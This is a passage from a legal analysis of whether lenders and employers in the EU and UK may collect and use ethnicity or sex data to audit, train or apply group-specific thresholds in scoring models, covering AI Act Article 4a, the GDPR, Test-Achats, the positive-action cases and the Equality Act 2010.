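A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 4a already applies, so a bank can now use ethnicity data to check for bias, although the duty to check doesn't begin for more than a year.

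#### Whether the conditions allow a threshold rule

Article 4a has six conditions in addition to strict necessity. A lender can usually meet them when it uses a sample of people to fit or audit a rule, but they are much harder to meet when applying the rule requires every new applicant's ethnicity.

- **Other data must be inadequate.** The lender has to show that it couldn't correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. Synthetic records can't reveal a real applicant's group. But a group-blind rule doesn't need that group, and for H and L it equalized true positive rates at a cost of four more points of accuracy. A court would have to decide whether that correction is effective enough.
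- **The lender must limit reuse and protect privacy,** including by pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. This is straightforward for a test sample. A threshold rule has to link each applicant to their group again to make the decision.
- **The lender must control and document access.** Both uses can comply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the conditions into questions for recruiters, asks whether logs record every instance of access. With a threshold rule, the log would have an entry for every applicant.
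- **No other party may have access.** A bank that buys its scores couldn't send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor so that the vendor could apply the thresholds. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive anonymized data from a body that collected it lawfully, such as a national statistics office.
- **The lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias,** or when the retention period ends, if that is sooner. A group-blind rule keeps working after the lender deletes the sample. A group-aware rule stops working as soon as the lender stops collecting ethnicity. The lender could delete each applicant's record right after the decision, but it would still be collecting the data indefinitely.
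- **The lender must record its reasons,** including why other data would not have worked. This is again harder for a threshold rule if a group-blind one would do.

The strict necessity test supports the same conclusion. As van Bekkum explains, the Court of Justice considers a measure necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim.

Van Bekkum reads the original exception even more narrowly. It referred to a duty to examine training, validation and testing data, so in his view it covered bias in those datasets but not in the finished model or its use. The drafting history supports his view that the exception did not cover bias in use. The Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), also covered "monitoring" bias, but the final text dropped that word. Van Bekkum concludes that lawmakers wanted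 to prevent companies from continuously using sensitive data.

His reading seems too narrow for the finished model. The AI Act defines testing data as data for evaluating the system, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Checking the system's decisions on those data for bias is an obvious way to use them. But the definitions support van Bekkum on threshold rules. The Act separately defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces its output, and an applicant's ethnicity would be input data if it determined the threshold.

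The 2026 amendment supports a broader reading for audits. The part of Article 4a that covers deployers doesn't mention datasets, and deployers often have no training data to examine, so it would achieve little if it didn't let them check a system in use. But it still requires strict necessity and deletion of the data, so the text supports fitting a rule and auditing it periodically much better than it supports using ethnicity in every decision. No court appears to have ruled on this. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Commission and the regulators have been preparing joint guidelines that will address bias detection.

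#### The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground

A lender that meets Article 4a's conditions also needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. But that duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and Article 4a creates no such duty for deployers or for other systems.

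Those organizations would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest, which gives people a right to object. If many people object, the sample may no longer be representative. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to the rules from the Digital Omnibus on AI and a companion package that would amend the GDPR.

### Whether the lender may decide by group

EU law bans discrimination by ethnicity and sex in both employment and services such as lending. Its general directives on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment, though national laws often go further.

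An organization can justify direct discrimination only if it is based on age or falls under one of a few narrow exceptions. It can justify indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact, if its neutral rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Suppose H and L are ethnic groups and the lender uses a threshold of 1 for H and −1 for L. Two applicants who score 0 each have a 50% chance of repaying, but the lender refuses the one from H and approves the one from L. This is direct discrimination unless the lender can defend it as positive action, the EU term for measures that help a disadvantaged group.

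With a single threshold, the lender approves a far smaller share of L than of H, so an applicant from L could claim indirect discrimination. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether a less harmful rule could have achieved it, such as an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in approval rates. European lenders therefore have a clearer legal reason to search for such a model than US lenders outside the mortgage market, where federal regulators now say the law does not allow disparate-impact claims.

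#### Accurate statistics are not a defense

The Court of Justice considered statistical differences between groups in the insurance case *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive let member states permit different premiums and benefits for men and women if accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exception, effective December 21, 2012. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable, and that an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's purpose.

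*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) concludes that even an accurate estimate based on group averages may not give an organization a lawful reason to treat an individual differently. This undermines the argument that separate thresholds are fair when a score means different things for men and women. The case for thresholds that equalize error rates is even weaker, because they usually make decisions less accurate.

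Insurers could still record customers' sex after the ruling. In guidelines issued after the judgment, the Commission said they could use it to estimate total risk and set aside reserves, as long as individual men and women paid the same. Insurers could also charge more for cars with larger engines, even if men drove more of them.

#### The limits of positive action

EU law allows positive action. The directive at issue in *Test-Achats* lets member states adopt "specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex", and the directive on ethnicity has a similar provision. Because both give this power to member states, a private lender may need a national law that authorizes its plan.

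The leading cases concern women applying for public-sector jobs:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because an individual man could still win if reasons specific to him tilted the balance.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

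Separate thresholds would have trouble with all three because they are automatic, don't consider the individual, and can favor people who are much less likely to repay, as the thresholds for H and L do. A lender could limit the preference to applicants with nearly equal scores and have a person review each case, but that would close little of the gap.

The lender could reply that a loan to one person needn't take a loan from another, whereas a job goes to only one candidate, and that the Court has not ruled on thresholds for a credit score. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that EU law aims at substantive equality, meaning equality in people's actual circumstances as well as in the rules. That aim makes corrective measures easier to defend. But they class equalized odds and equal opportunity as criteria that preserve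 bias, because both take past outcomes as the standard. Their argument would therefore better support changing approval rates than equalizing error rates.

#### Rules that never receive group membership

A group-blind rule can still face a direct-discrimination claim, though it avoids the most obvious one. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six metres above the ground, out of residents' reach, in a mostly Roma district. The EU Court of Justice said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the residents' ethnicity. A lender that adjusts a group-blind model to approve more members of one ethnic group could face the same argument.

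*Jyske Finans* (2017) is more favorable to lenders. A Danish finance company asked a customer for extra identification because he was born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, partly because country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin.

Legal scholars commonly treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, but *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some of these systems discriminate directly, for example by relying on a close proxy. On this view, the legal risk of a group-blind rule depends heavily on which features it uses. A rule that gives more weight to a steady rent record is much safer than one that reconstructs ethnicity from names.

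The best group-blind rule may also create a data protection problem. If the lender calculates each applicant's probability of belonging to each group, it may be processing ethnicity data under the reasoning in *Lindenapotheke*. Training a single model that outputs only a decision would reduce this risk, though courts have not addressed either approach.

### The United Kingdom

British law distinguishes more explicitly between using sensitive data for audits and using it to make decisions about individuals. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 9, and the Data Protection Act 2018 adds an exception for monitoring equality. The exception lets organizations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, but it does not apply to processing for "measures or decisions with respect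 to a particular data subject". It therefore covers an audit but not a rule that uses an applicant's ethnicity to choose their threshold.

The ICO's guidance on AI gives the example of a recruiter that asks a sample of job applicants about their religion to test whether its CV-scoring system disadvantages people of some religions. It is less clear whether the exception covers training a model or fitting thresholds. Both go beyond reviewing equality, but neither involves a decision about anyone in the sample. When the ICO audited recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some inferred candidates' ethnicity or gender from their names, and said these inferences were not accurate enough to monitor bias.

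The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use special categories of data. To make such a decision, a lender generally needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. The lender can't rely on the equality exception to meet the public interest condition because that exception doesn't cover decisions about individuals.

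#### The Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination in much the same terms as EU law. Direct discrimination can be justified only if it is based on age. Lenders may also consider age when they assess risk, provided they use relevant information from a reasonable source.

Good intentions don't excuse direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When a husband and wife who were both 61 went swimming, only the husband had to pay. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that this was sex discrimination, even though the council wanted to help pensioners. A lender that sets separate thresholds to help a disadvantaged group would face the same objection, and so might a lender that uses a perfect proxy for sex.

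The UK's Equality Act 2010 allows more positive action in services than in hiring. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only if the candidates are equally qualified, and only case by case. For services, the Act allows any proportionate way of helping people overcome a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed a small housing charity to, in practice, reserve its homes for Orthodox Jews, given the evidence of the community's needs and disadvantages.

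That case is the best British precedent for a lender with two thresholds, because the court accepted a firm group preference without requiring a comparison of every pair of applicants. But the charity controlled only a small share of local social housing, so people outside the community lost little. A large bank that refused creditworthy applicants in H would find it much harder to show that its rule was proportionate. Lowering the threshold for L alone would be easier to defend than also raising it for H, but the bank would still need a lawful way to use ethnicity data in each decision.

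Public bodies also have a positive duty to consider equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police force had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty gives public bodies a strong reason to audit their classifiers, but it does not authorize them to set different thresholds for different groups.

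### How the rules compare

The table covers race and ethnicity. Sex is easier to record in Europe and the UK, but the limits on using it at test time are similar. "Unsettled" means the law's wording leaves real doubt and no court appears to have resolved it.

| | May collect it | May use it in training | May use it for audit | May use it at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit | Mortgages and self-tests | Unsettled | Yes | No |
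| US employment tests | Yes | Unsettled, but usually safer | Yes | No |
| US government decisions | Yes | Unsettled | Yes | Almost never |
| EU credit | For bias work, under Article 4a | Yes, but how far is unsettled | Yes, under strict conditions | Almost certainly not |
| EU employment | For bias work, under Article 4a | Yes, but how far is unsettled | Yes, under strict conditions | Unsettled, but no automatic preference |
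| EU police and courts | If strictly necessary | Yes, but how far is unsettled | Yes, under strict conditions | Almost certainly not |
| UK credit | For equality monitoring | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled, but unlikely |
| UK employment | For equality monitoring | Unsettled | Yes | At most to break ties |
| UK public services | For equality monitoring | Unsettled | Yes, and often expected | Unsettled, but unlikely |
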